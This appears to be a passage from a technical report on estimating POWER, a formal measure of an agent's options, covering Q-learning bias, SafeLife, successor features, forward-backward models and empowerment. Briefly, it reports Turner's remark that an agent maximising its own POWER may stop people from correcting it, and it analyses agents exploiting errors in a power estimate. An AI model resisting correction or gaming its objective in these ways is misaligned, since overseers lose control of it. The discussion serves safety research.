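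Learned values behave differently. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, keeps an estimate called a Q-value for each action in each state. It repeatedly moves each Q-value towards the reward plus γ times the largest Q-value in the next state. These estimates contain errors, and taking the largest one favours actions whose errors are positive.

The largest estimate can be too high even when the errors cancel out across actions. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved this for a state where all m actions have the same true value. If the estimates are correct on average but have a mean squared error of C, the largest is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). With five actions and a C of 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, the largest estimate is at least 0.05 too high. This minimum occurs when four estimates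 are 0.05 too high and the fifth is 0.2 too low.

*Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (Omura, Ota and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of learning values in a small experiment that adds zero-mean random noise to the Q-values used in each update. Q-learning settled on values above the true optimum. SARSA, which averages over the current policy's actions instead of taking the maximum, was barely affected by the noise. But it was slower to reach the optimal values, because the policy had to improve first. Until then, SARSA's values describe what the current policy achieves, as suboptimal POWER does.

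Whether an estimate is too high or too low depends on which quantity the researcher wants to measure. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) defines overestimation as a Q-value above the true value of the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest Q-value. Suppose the greedy policy achieves 0.60 per step, the learned estimate is 0.70 and the optimum is 0.80. The estimate is too high for the greedy policy but too low for POWER, which is based on optimal value.

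### How uneven errors change a ranking

Overestimation can change the ranking of states because the errors usually differ between states. *ADDQ* (2025) derives a lower bound on the overestimation in a simple environment and finds that the bound grows with the number of actions and the variance of the rewards. This is a particular problem for POWER, because a state with many useless actions can look like a state with many real options.

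Suppose the shutdown state has ten buttons that do nothing. Its POWER is still 1/2 under uniform IID rewards, and at γ = 0.99 its average value is 50 out of a possible 100. Now suppose that at every update, each button's estimate is off by a new random amount between −0.25 and 0.25.

The largest of these ten errors averages 0.25 × 9/11, or about 0.20. Each update adds this amount to the next state's value, and because the next state is shutdown again, the error accumulates. The learned value settles where the bias reproduces itself:

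bias = γ × (bias + 0.20)

The solution is a bias of about 20, so the learned value is 70 instead of 50, and the estimated POWER is about 0.70.

In another state, by contrast, the agent chooses once between two dead ends, each with only one available action. This state's POWER is 2/3, and learned estimates stay close to 0.67 because there is nothing left to maximise over after the first choice. Shutdown now appears to give more power than a real choice, although no single error was larger than 0.25 on a scale of 100. Sampling more reward functions would not remove the bias, because it appears for every goal.

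Real learning errors are not this regular. In *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, Lee (2026) derived separate upper bounds for positive and negative errors and found that taking the maximum can amplify positive ones. Lee notes that the difference is between two upper bounds, so it may not appear in every training run. The problem can also worsen with more agents. If one planner chooses actions for N agents together, the number of joint actions grows exponentially with N, and the upper bound on overestimation in *QSIM* (2026) grows with √N, so it doubles when going from one agent to four.

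Double Q-learning reduces the bias by using one set of estimates to choose an action and another to evaluate it. An action that looks good in the first set because of a random error is unlikely to have the same error in the second. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested a version of this on Atari games by comparing the values the networks predicted with the rewards the learned policies collected. Ordinary deep Q-learning overestimated the rewards, sometimes by a very large margin, and in some games its scores fell when the overestimation began. The double version's predictions were much closer to the measured rewards, and it scored better on several games.

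The same comparison would work for POWER. A researcher can train a policy for each of a few dozen goals, run it from the states of interest, and compare the measured values with the predicted ones. If the researcher keeps the best of several policies for each goal, the final measurement has to come from new runs, because reusing the runs that were used to choose the policy would introduce the same upward bias.

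### Learned values in SafeLife

The SafeLife experiments are an example of learning values for a random goal in a large environment. Turner and colleagues used attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing its ability to pursue auxiliary goals. Their main experiment used just one auxiliary goal.

They trained the agent in three stages:

1. The agent explored at random, and the researchers trained the compressing network described earlier, an autoencoder, whose output became the auxiliary reward.
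2. For the next million steps, the agent learned Q-values for that reward. The researchers used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and modified it to predict a value for each action.
3. They then froze these Q-values and trained a new policy on the actual task for 3.9 million steps, with the penalty included.

The task rewarded the agent for creating or removing certain patterns of cells. It gave no reward for leaving the green cells alone, so the researchers measured side effects by the disturbance to those cells. The table compares the agent with one trained by ordinary PPO.

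| Task | Side effects, relative to PPO | Reward, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Create patterns, with more green cells present | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

The autoencoder probably helped. When the auxiliary reward was instead a random weighting of a shrunken image, side effects fell by about half in the task with randomly appearing cells but only slightly in the others.

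Turner reports that one auxiliary goal worked well in SafeLife and that, unexpectedly, four or eight did worse. An earlier, much smaller environment had needed about five for good performance. He suspected that optimal values are strongly correlated across reward functions, so an action that destroys many options also lowers the optimal value for almost any particular goal. If that were true in general, a small sample of goals could often be enough to identify which states have more POWER. The experiment didn't test this, and the poor results with more goals remain unexplained.

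### Why the SafeLife penalty is not an estimate of POWER

The penalty is based on the absolute difference between a goal's value after an action and its value after doing nothing, whereas POWER measures the level of ability, averaged over many goals. An agent could have a great deal of POWER and receive no penalty as long as its actions left that ability unchanged.

Some errors that would spoil a POWER estimate also leave the penalty unchanged. If the learned Q-values are 20 too high for every action, the excess cancels when one action's Q-value is subtracted from another's. Errors that differ between actions don't cancel, and because the penalty uses absolute values, they make harmless actions look harmful. Good results in SafeLife therefore don't show that the Q-values were accurate. The Q-values came from training a policy for the auxiliary goal, and Turner describes the penalty as using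 on-policy values, meaning the value of the policy the agent has learned.

There is still a formal connection with POWER. Turner analyses an agent that doesn't know its true goal yet but has a probability p of learning it at each step. While it waits, its best policy is the one that is optimal for this reward, with discount rate (1 − p)γ:

(1 − p) × average reward of s + p × average optimal value of s

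The agent should therefore balance the reward it expects now against its ability to pursue whatever goal it is given later. But this formula encourages the agent to increase that ability, while the SafeLife penalty discourages it. Turner says that an agent that maximises its own POWER may stop people from correcting it, which is a reason to be cautious about the formula.

Training a separate policy for each goal also takes a lot of compute. PPO took six GPU-hours for five million steps, or about 1.2 GPU-hours per million. At a million steps per goal, training on 18,400 auxiliary goals, the number from the earlier sampling bound, would take about 22,000 GPU-hours, or two and a half years on one GPU. This is a strong reason to look for a single model that can estimate values for many rewards.

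### Measuring the power of imperfect people

Heitzig and Potham's measure includes imperfect planning in its definition. It is based on how likely a person is to achieve each goal, given a model of how people actually behave. In the 2025 version, a person acts partly out of habit and partly by choosing at random, with better actions more likely. The measure combines the probabilities of success for all goals into a number of bits, as described earlier.

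This can change which situation gives a person more power. Suppose a robot offers someone a menu with k options, each of which achieves a different goal. A person who makes no mistakes has log₂ k bits of power, so more options are always better. A person who sometimes picks the wrong option finds the right one with probability

e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

where β measures how reliably they choose. With β = 3 and the recommended exponent ζ = 2, the two cases look like this:

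| Options on the menu | Power if the person makes no mistakes | Power if β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 4.2 bits | 2.4 bits |
| 100 | 6.6 bits | 1.5 bits |

The best menu for the imperfect person has about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, which is 19 here. With 100 options, they find the right one only 17% of the time.

The measure also combines the power of different people. If person h has I_h bits, the total is

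−log₂ of the sum over people of 2^(−ξ × I_h)

where a larger ξ gives more weight to people with little power. At ξ = 1, two people with one bit each have a total of 0. If one person drops to zero bits, the total stays below 0 however much power the other gains. A robot that maximises this total therefore can't justify taking away one person's last choice by giving another person more. The full objective also adds up power over time, with a discount.

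In small environments where no state can recur, a computer can calculate all these quantities exactly by working backwards from the final states. For larger environments, Heitzig and Potham propose learning the quantities in two phases. The robot first learns how a person would act given each goal. It then learns its own policy and the person's chances of success together, while drawing new goals. They expected the first phase to work reliably but were less sure about the second, because the robot's policy and the person's chances of success depend on each other.

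They tested the method in one small gridworld with one robot and one person. A locked door blocked the person's path, and every open cell counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without being told which cell the person wanted to reach. The values were stored in a table, so the test gives little evidence about how well neural networks would estimate them. Heitzig and Potham's 2026 sequel revises the formulas and derives more of them from axioms. It analyses simple theoretical examples and leaves estimation in large environments to a later paper.

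### What happens when an agent maximises the estimate

An agent that maximises an estimate of power will tend to choose actions for which the estimate is too high. The same effect inflates values in Q-learning, but here it influences what happens in the world.

Suppose a robot compares 100 plans, each of which would leave a person with 2 bits of power. Its estimates are correct on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of half a bit. The plan with the highest estimate will appear to give about 3.3 bits, or about 3.9 bits if the robot compares 10,000 plans. The person gets 2 bits in both cases, so the more plans the robot compares, the more it overestimates the power that its chosen plan gives.

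The result is worse if some plans harm people in ways the estimate misses. A plan that leaves someone with half a bit but is estimated to give 4 bits will rank above a plan correctly estimated to give 3. Such a plan may be very rare. A researcher who checks a random sample of plans would probably never see it, but an agent that searches for the highest estimate is likely to find it.

The errors can come from the model of human behaviour. In the menu example, a robot that wrongly assumes people never make mistakes would offer 100 options and credit the person with 6.6 bits, when the person has only 1.5. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models, leading to what they call wishful thinking. Their sequel extends the warning to the choice of possible goals and how finely the model divides the world. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues mention a companion manuscript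 on how optimizing such an objective can exploit its set of goals.

The SafeLife method has a similar weakness. It trains its final policy for millions of steps against a frozen set of Q-values, so it doesn't penalize damaging actions that leave those values unchanged. Turner and colleagues note that the Q-values may not reflect an agent's more distant effects.

To limit these risks, Heitzig and Potham's robot doesn't always take the action with the highest estimate. In the 2026 version, it chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(β_r × Q_r), where Q_r is the estimated long-term power in bits and β_r controls how strongly the robot favours higher estimates. With β_r = 5, an action that looks 0.1 bits better is only 1.4 times as likely to be chosen, so small errors have little influence. But an action that looks 3 bits better is about 33,000 times as likely, so a large error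 still determines the robot's choice. Lowering β_r reduces this risk but makes the robot more often choose actions that really are disempowering.

A second, separately trained estimator could evaluate the chosen action, as in double Q-learning. This works well against random errors, which the two estimators are unlikely to share. It helps much less if both rely on the same inaccurate model of people, because they would overestimate the value of the same plans.

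## Can one trained model supply values for every reward function?

One trained model can supply values for a wide range of reward functions, but a model of practical size can't give accurate values for all of them. The approach works well for goals such as reaching a particular state and for rewards built from a few features, but badly when every state has an independent reward. Researchers have trained such models to carry out new tasks. The models could also be used to estimate POWER, but nobody appears to have published an estimate based on the successor-feature or forward-backward models described below.

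Training one shared model is attractive because it saves computation. A researcher doesn't have to train a separate policy for each of 18,400 sampled goals, and once the model is trained, finding the value for a new goal takes only a short calculation.

### Giving the goal to the network

An ordinary value network takes a state as input and returns its value for one fixed goal. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, made the goal a second input:

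V(s, g; θ)

Here g describes the goal and θ is the network's trained parameters. One way to train the network starts with observed values for many pairs of states and goals. It finds a short list of numbers for each state and for each goal, so that the lists together reproduce those values, then trains networks to produce the lists. Schaul and colleagues showed that the result can generalise to goals outside the training data.

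To estimate POWER, a researcher would draw goals g₁ to gₙ, read off a value for each, and average

(1 − γ)/γ × [V(s, gᵢ; θ) − Rᵢ(s)]

where Rᵢ is the reward function for goal gᵢ.

The closest published work is by Krakovna and colleagues, who trained a network of this kind to estimate average optimal value in gridworlds. The network turned the agent's state and the goal state into five numbers each and combined the two lists into a value. Agents received the average value over 10 sampled goals as an extra reward for keeping future tasks achievable. The table shows how many side effects the agents caused per episode.

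| Environment | No extra reward | Exact values | Network's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Box in the way | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Two boxes and two coins | 2 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Three boxes and three coins | 3 | Ran out of memory | 1.04 |

The network made a larger environment feasible but was somewhat less reliable. The researchers compared the two versions' behaviour but did not report how accurate the network's values were. The versions also used different discount rates (0.99 for exact values and 0.95 for the network), so the extra side effects can't all be attributed to the network.

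A universal value function gives values only for the kind of goal it takes as input. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, point out that a model trained to reach single target states doesn't automatically handle reaching the nearer of two targets, or reaching one while avoiding forbidden states.

### Reusing a library of policies

Successor features supply values for every reward function that is a weighted sum of chosen features, R(s) = w · φ(s). *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) combined them with a way of reusing old policies on new tasks.

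The successor features of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect to collect. Write ψⱼ(s, a) for these totals when the agent starts in state s, takes action a and then follows policy j. The value of doing so is

ψⱼ(s, a) · w

With one feature per state, ψⱼ(s, a) is a visit distribution. The totals don't depend on the weights, so the model can learn them once and evaluate the policy for any new w with one multiplication per feature. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (2022) calls this generalised policy evaluation.

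Generalised policy improvement then combines the stored policies. In each state, the agent considers every possible first action followed by every stored policy, and takes the first action of the best combination. It makes the same comparison again in the next state. The resulting policy is at least as good as every policy in the library, which gives

L(s, w) ≤ value of the combined policy ≤ optimal value

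where L(s, w) is the largest ψⱼ(s, a) · w over all actions and stored policies.

Suppose the agent is in the low state of the right-hand room, with γ = 0.5. The library contains a "stay" policy, which always remains in the current state, and a "switch" policy, which always moves to the other one. A new reward function gives 0.2 to low and 0.9 to high.

| First action | Policy followed afterwards | Visits to low | Visits to high | Value |
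|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remain in low | Stay | 2 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Remain in low | Switch | 5/3 | 1/3 | 0.63 |
| Move to high | Stay | 1 | 1 | 1.10 |
| Move to high | Switch | 4/3 | 2/3 | 0.87 |

The stored policies are worth 0.40 and 0.87 on their own. Moving to high and then staying there is worth 1.10, so L(s, w) = 1.10. This is also the optimal value, although neither stored policy behaves that way from low.

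The bound can be loose. If the library held only "switch", L would be 0.87. The combined policy would still be optimal, because it would compare its options again on reaching high and remain there. A researcher could learn this by running the policy, but not from L alone.

The POWER estimate comes from drawing weights w₁ to wₙ and averaging

(1 − γ)/γ × [L(s, wᵢ) − φ(s) · wᵢ]

With exact successor features, this average does not exceed POWER, apart from sampling error. For uniform IID rewards in the example, the two stored policies alone would give 0.61, because they make the same visits as the two policies available from low in the left-hand room. Allowing a different first action raises the estimate to the correct value, 0.67.

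Learned successor features can break the guarantee, since an overestimated total can push L above the optimal value. *Predictive representations* (2024) notes that learning successor features together with a policy introduces Q-learning's usual overestimation bias.

The main practical difficulty is choosing the library. A library with every nondominated policy would make the bound exact, but Regan and Boutilier found thousands of such policies with only eight reward dimensions. *Successor Feature Sets* (2021) represents the successor features of all policies at once, much like the shape K(s), but its exact method is practical only in small, known environments.

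*Universal Successor Features Approximators* (2018) instead trains one network that takes a description of the policy as an input, and demonstrates it in a first-person 3D environment. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) explains that this approach becomes a universal value function if the chosen policy is always optimal for the current task.

### Turning a reward function into a vector

Forward-backward representations learn their own features. In the method of Touati and Ollivier, the backward part, B(s′), assigns d numbers to each state. The forward part, F(s, a, z), assigns d numbers to what happens if the agent takes action a and then follows the policy labelled z. (In the general version, B also takes an action as input, which POWER doesn't need because its rewards depend only on states.)

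Training adjusts both parts so that

F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ≈ discounted visits to s′ ÷ share of the training data at s′

In each state s, policy z is defined to take the action a with the largest F(s, a, z) · z. Training requires no rewards, only observed transitions and randomly drawn labels z.

A reward function R then becomes a vector and a value:

z_R = average of R(s′)B(s′) over the training data

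V(s, R, γ) ≈ the largest F(s, a, z_R) · z_R over all actions

This works because F(s, a, z) · z_R is the value, under reward function R, of taking action a in state s and then following policy z. When z = z_R, the policy picks the action with the highest such value in every state. Changing one action can't improve such a policy, so it is optimal.

To estimate POWER, a researcher would sample reward functions, convert each to a vector, use the vector to estimate the function's optimal value, apply POWER's two corrections and average the results. Suppose d = 100 and each conversion averages over 10,000 stored states. Converting 18,400 reward functions then takes about 18 billion multiplications, or 18 seconds at a billion per second. The same vectors work for every starting state, so the researcher can still make paired comparisons between states.

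With one dimension per state, the method can be exact. B can mark each state separately, so z_R is the full list of rewards and F gives the visit distribution of the optimal policy. But this doesn't compress anything, since F must still encode the solution to every planning problem.

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs. A 220-cell grid with five actions needs at least 1,100 dimensions, or 220 if rewards depend only on the state. With fewer dimensions, the error in the predicted optimal value can be arbitrarily large for some reward functions.

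Touati and Ollivier also bound the error from imperfect training. If F · B is wrong by ε on average and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the chosen policy's value is within 3ε/(1 − γ) of optimal, or about 3ε on POWER's scale. At γ = 0.99, the quantities that F · B must match average 100, so guaranteeing an error below 0.01 on POWER's scale would require F · B to be accurate to about one part in 30,000. Actual errors may be much smaller than the bound, but researchers have to measure them.

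### Why independent rewards are a bad case

A model with d dimensions represents each reward function as a vector of only d numbers. If two reward functions have the same vector, the model assigns them the same policy and values. Touati and Ollivier describe the extreme case: "Any reward uncorrelated to B is treated as 0."

IID rewards vary equally in every direction, so no small set of features captures most of the variation. With N equally common states, d features capture d/N of it on average. A model with 100 features captures 45% on a 220-cell grid, but only 0.01% on a million-cell grid.

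What the model can still achieve depends on which features it keeps. Suppose a very far-sighted agent can settle in any of a million cells. The table compares two sets of 100 features. Each feature in the first set averages the rewards over a region of 10,000 cells, while each feature in the second records one cell's reward.

| What the model knows about the rewards | POWER, uniform rewards | Average per step, Gaussian rewards |
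|---|---|---|
| The average in each of 100 regions | 0.507 | 0.025 |
| The reward in each of 100 cells | 0.990 | 2.51 |
| The reward in every cell | 0.999999 | 4.86 |

Regional averages of independent rewards are nearly identical, so choosing the best region hardly helps. Using single cells works better, but the estimate then measures access to only 100 arbitrary cells. This can badly distort a comparison between two positions, even if the average looks close to correct.

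In *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, Ollivier (2025) found the same preference for narrow features by analysing the best possible objective for training a zero-shot model, which produces a policy for a new reward function without further training. This objective is the average reward that the model's policies collect over a chosen distribution of reward functions and starting states. Apart from POWER's corrections, it is suboptimal POWER averaged over starting states.

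Ollivier proved that a computer can optimise this objective directly for several reward distributions, including independent Gaussian rewards. For a far-sighted agent that can reach and stay in any state, the best single feature compares the rewards in two states, and the agent goes to the better one. This agent collects an average of 0.56 per step, whereas an agent that knew every reward on a 220-cell grid would collect about 2.8.

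With Gaussian IID rewards and a least-squares fit, the part of the reward function that the features miss averages to zero. If the model also predicts its feature totals correctly, its average predicted value equals the average reward its policies actually collect, which cannot exceed the average optimal value. The compression can therefore make the POWER estimate too low, but not too high. This may not hold for other reward distributions.

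A model that averages over regions loses less detail when rewards are smooth, meaning that nearby states have similar values. If a researcher only needs rewards for reaching a single state, Ollivier recommends using a universal value function directly. For broader use, Ollivier suggests training on a mixture of reward distributions, but the paper is theoretical and does not test how well this works.

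If the reward depends only on a few known features, B can take those features as input instead of the full state. In the video game Ms. Pacman, Touati and Ollivier gave B only the player's position. The model could then represent rewards that depend on position in complicated ways, without using dimensions to represent the monsters. F still needs the full state, because the monsters affect where the player can go.

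Rewards that the features can closely approximate are less of a problem. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that performance guarantees are possible even when no weighting of the features reproduces the reward exactly. If the fitted reward is within ε of the true reward in every state, using it changes the POWER estimate by at most ε, because POWER is a weighted average of rewards.

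### How well the trained models perform

Touati and Ollivier tested their method in two mazes, a simulated robot arm and Ms. Pacman. Performance generally improved with more dimensions, and at its best setting the method matched deep Q-learning agents trained to reach goals. In Ms. Pacman, the goals were 148 positions on the screen, and ordinary Q-learning failed to learn to reach them until they added a technique for learning from missed goals. With 25 dimensions in the simpler maze, the agent often stopped right next to its goal because the model had blurred the reward across neighbouring cells.

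Training can also fail in a tiny environment. The policy depends on F, and F must predict where that policy leads, so a change in either one changes the other during training. Zheng and colleagues proved that the standard convergence argument for value iteration does not apply to this loop. In an environment with three states and three actions, the predicted visits and optimal values still had clear errors after 100,000 training steps.

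The alternative, one-step forward-backward learning, predicts visits only for the policy that collected the data, then improves on that policy once. In the three-state test, its errors relative to its own target fell below one in a million. Across 10 simulated domains, it scored 24% higher than the original method on average, but the results varied widely. It scored 645 for a four-legged robot, compared with 246 for the original method, while in one task with a single cube both methods succeeded at most 3% of the time.

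The one-step model gains this stability but can underestimate POWER, because it predicts the value of choosing the best first action and then returning to the old policy. This value is the lower bound L with a library of one. In the room example with only "switch" in the library, the model would give 0.87, while the optimal value is 1.10.

*Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) presents a simpler method that learns features by predicting the next state. With prediction alone, the features tend to become too similar to be useful, but an added penalty prevents this and makes the method competitive with more complicated ones.

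Other recent work improves how a model converts a reward function into a vector. The usual method is a least-squares fit, which can miss a few highly rewarded states because it must also fit all the others. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, adjust the vector to separate high-reward states from low-reward ones. With one set of learned features, this adjustment raised the average success rate on nine navigation and manipulation tasks from 31.1% to 39.1%. An agent trained directly to reach goals averaged 37.7%, but did better on some of the manipulation tasks.

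Adding dimensions did not reliably help the least-squares fit. In one maze, going from 50 to 500 dimensions cut its success rate from 74% to 9%, while the adjusted vector still succeeded 80% of the time. A larger model can in principle represent more reward functions, but training may not produce features that fit them well.

Success rates don't show whether the predicted values are accurate. Tu and colleagues prove that a policy's loss is at most the largest reward error multiplied by the difference between the policy's visits and those of the optimal policy. A reward error that leaves the policy unchanged therefore doesn't affect behaviour, but it can still make the model's predicted values inaccurate.

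Their method also rescales the vector to length 1, which discards the units needed for a POWER estimate. A researcher would have to run each policy and measure the reward it collects, which would give an estimate of suboptimal POWER. Adjusting the vector takes less than a second per reward function on their main benchmark, so 18,400 reward functions would take up to about five hours, not counting the time to run the policies.

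The main comparisons are with other shared models or goal-trained agents. They don't measure the gap to an agent trained separately on each task, which would better show how far the values fall below optimal.

### Learning the environment without rewards

A model can't predict the value of states missing from its training data. Reward-free exploration addresses this by having an agent explore without a reward function, then plan for whatever reward functions it is given later.

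Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the number of exploration episodes needs to grow no faster than

H⁵S²A/ε²

apart from logarithms and lower-order terms. H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and ε the permitted loss in value. With high probability, the same data are then enough to plan for any number of reward functions. Sampling more goals for a POWER estimate therefore requires more planning but no more exploration.

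*Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) uses a simpler approach that explores to reduce the value error of every policy under every reward function. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports a later bound of roughly SAH(S + ln(1/δ))/ε² episodes, where δ is the chance of failure and each episode's total reward is scaled to at most 1. For a 220-cell grid with five actions, 460 steps per episode, an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, this is about a trillion episodes, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

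This is a worst-case guarantee for environments where actions can have random results. If a researcher knows that every action on the grid has a fixed result, they can learn the whole environment by trying each of the 1,100 state-action pairs once. A simulator also helps, especially one that can start from any state.

When the number of reward functions is fixed in advance, as it can be for POWER, the requirement can grow in proportion to the number of states, S, instead of S². The same paper describes a bound of H³SA × ln N × ln(1/δ)/ε² for N reward functions. This bound grows faster with episode length, so it isn't always smaller.

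Methods for very large environments need some structure that makes unvisited states predictable. *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) studies environments whose transitions depend linearly on d unknown numbers. Its method needs about H⁵d²/ε² episodes, with no direct dependence on the number of states. The paper proves that every method needs at least about H²d/ε² episodes in the worst case. These results assume that the linear description is correct, but a neural network's learned features usually give only an approximate one.

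### A first test for POWER

The 220-cell grid would be a good test for a forward-backward estimate, because value iteration can produce an accurate map for comparison in under a minute. A researcher could train models with 10, 50 and 220 dimensions on the same transitions and evaluate them on the same sampled rewards. With 220 dimensions, an exact representation exists, so any error in the model's values would come from training. Larger errors in the smaller models would suggest how much accuracy is lost through compression.

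The test should compare neighbouring cells as well as average values. At γ = 0.99, the values of neighbouring cells differ by at most 0.01, so a model with errors around 0.02 could give a nearly correct average for the grid and still rank many neighbours in the wrong order.

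## How does POWER compare with empowerment at the same state?

Empowerment depends on how many different futures an agent can reliably bring about, while POWER depends on how much those futures help it achieve its goals. If the agent chooses once among permanent outcomes, having more outcomes raises both measures. But if its choices are temporary or constrain each other, the state with more empowerment can have less POWER.

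### What empowerment measures

*Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) defines empowerment as the most information an agent could send from its actuators to its sensors through the environment. The three introduced the idea in 2005 as a general measure of an organism's options. For example, sugar gives a bacterium more options, as do social status for a chimpanzee and money for a person.

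The n-step empowerment of a state s is

Eₙ(s) = the maximum, over p(a₁, …, aₙ), of I(a₁, …, aₙ; sₙ)

Here p is a probability distribution over sequences of n actions the agent could take, and it need not match the agent's actual behaviour. The state after the last action is sₙ. I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about sₙ. Its maximum over p is the channel capacity.

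Suppose an agent has two buttons that open different doors. If each button always opens its own door, the agent has 1 bit of empowerment. If each opens the wrong door 10% of the time, it has 0.53 bits. If each is equally likely to open either door, it has 0 bits. When the doors lead to permanent outcomes with uniform IID rewards, POWER in these three cases is 0.67, 0.63 and 0.50.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment* that, in a deterministic environment, n-step empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in exactly n steps. On the earlier 3×3 grid, the agent can reach five cells in one step from the centre and three from a corner, so its one-step empowerment is 2.32 bits at the centre and 1.58 bits at the corner. In four steps, it can reach all nine cells from either start, so its four-step empowerment is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, at both.

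### Computing empowerment exactly

When actions have random results, researchers can compute empowerment with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm:

1. Give every action sequence the same probability.
2. Work out the average distribution of final states.
3. For each sequence, measure how far its own distribution of final states is from that average, in bits. This distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, d.
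4. Multiply the sequence's probability by 2ᵈ, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the estimated information stops changing.

Suppose one action leads to X, another to Y, and a third to X or Y with equal probability. The first two have a distance of 1 bit from the average and the third has a distance of 0, so each round doubles the weight of the first two relative to the third. The empowerment estimate rises from 0.67 bits to 0.80, 0.89 and 0.94, approaching 1 bit. The third action adds nothing to empowerment or POWER.

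Empowerment is hard to compute over many steps because the number of action sequences grows exponentially. Five actions give 5ⁿ sequences of n steps, or 3,125 for five steps and about 9.8 million for ten. On a 220-cell grid with random movement, a table of final-state probabilities for all ten-step sequences would have about 2 billion entries. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes a workaround called impoverished empowerment, which keeps only the sequences that contribute most to empowerment and builds longer ones from them.

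Researchers who don't know the probabilities can also mistake chance for control. Suppose an agent's actions have no effect and the final state is chosen at random from a million. If a researcher tries 1,024 action sequences once each, nearly all will end in different states. Counting the distinct final states would suggest that the agent has almost 10 bits of empowerment, when it has none. To tell control from chance, the researcher must try each sequence many times.

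Empowerment is much easier to compute in deterministic environments, because a search can track the set of reachable states without listing the action sequences. A ten-step empowerment map of all 220 cells takes at most 2.4 million moves, which is less than value iteration needs for five reward functions at γ = 0.99. But if the states are combinations of 50 yes/no features, the set of reachable states can become too large to store.

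The standard definition of empowerment also assumes that the agent chooses all its actions in advance. Suppose an agent first lands in one of two rooms with equal probability. In the first room, a red button leads to outcome X and a blue button leads to outcome Y. In the second room, the colours are swapped. An agent that must choose a colour in advance has no control over the outcome, so its two-step empowerment is 0 bits. An agent that can see which room it is in before choosing can always get the outcome it wants, and POWER takes this into account.

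Closed-loop empowerment solves this problem by letting later actions depend on what the agent observes. Salge and colleagues expected it to make little difference in most scenarios while requiring much more computation.

### Two states that change places

Suppose an agent in state A can choose between two permanent outcomes. In state B, it can choose among four states, but all four lead to the same permanent outcome. Rewards are uniform and IID.

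| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| One-step empowerment | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Empowerment over two or more steps | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| POWER at γ = 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| POWER at γ = 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

At A, the agent collects the better of two rewards forever, so its POWER is 2/3 at every discount rate. At B, it collects the best of four rewards once, which averages 4/5, and then a single reward forever, which averages 1/2. Weighting these averages by 1 − γ and γ gives B a POWER of 0.8 − 0.3γ, which is higher than A's when γ is below 4/9 and lower when γ is above it.

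One-step empowerment therefore ranks the states wrongly for a far-sighted agent, and two-step empowerment does so for a short-sighted one. The sizes of the differences don't match either. Going from two options to four doubles one-step empowerment but raises the average best reward only from 0.67 to 0.80.

### Three objections to empowerment

An appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* argues that empowerment gives unintuitive results in some environments. It first objects that the choice of horizon n is arbitrary and ignores the agent's discount rate. A short horizon misses anything beyond it, while on a connected grid where the agent can stay put, a long enough horizon gives every cell the same empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues see the horizon as the agent's foresight, since empowerment jumps when a longer horizon brings something useful within reach, such as an object the agent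 can move.

Researchers using POWER face a similar choice, because they have to pick γ unless they are studying a particular agent. Empowerment can use γ too, if the horizon is random and each horizon is γ times as likely as the one a step shorter. If the agent chooses uniformly at random, A then has 1 bit and B has 2(1 − γ) bits. The ranking changes at γ = 1/2 for empowerment and at 4/9 for POWER, so the two measures rank A and B differently only when γ is between those values.

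The second objection is that empowerment may not converge as the horizon grows. Suppose an agent in a hallway must enter one of two rooms, then return to the hallway, and so on forever. It can be in two places after an odd number of steps but only one after an even number, so its empowerment alternates between 1 bit and 0. Its POWER, however, approaches 7/12 as γ approaches 1.

The third objection is that empowerment misses independent control at different times. Suppose an agent enters one of two rooms and then ends in one of two permanent outcomes. In one building each room leads to a different outcome, while in a second building each room leads to both. After any number of steps, the agent can be in either of two places, so its empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon in both buildings. But the agent can choose the better room and then the better outcome only in the second building. At γ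 = 0.5, its POWER is 0.62 in the first building and 0.67 in the second.

### Counting whole trajectories

According to the appendix, empowerment could be adjusted to handle these cases, perhaps by measuring the capacity from actions to whole trajectories instead of final states. This works for the two buildings. The first allows two paths, which gives 1 bit, and the second allows four, which gives 2 bits. The paper still presents POWER as preferable for MDPs because it is based on optimal value.

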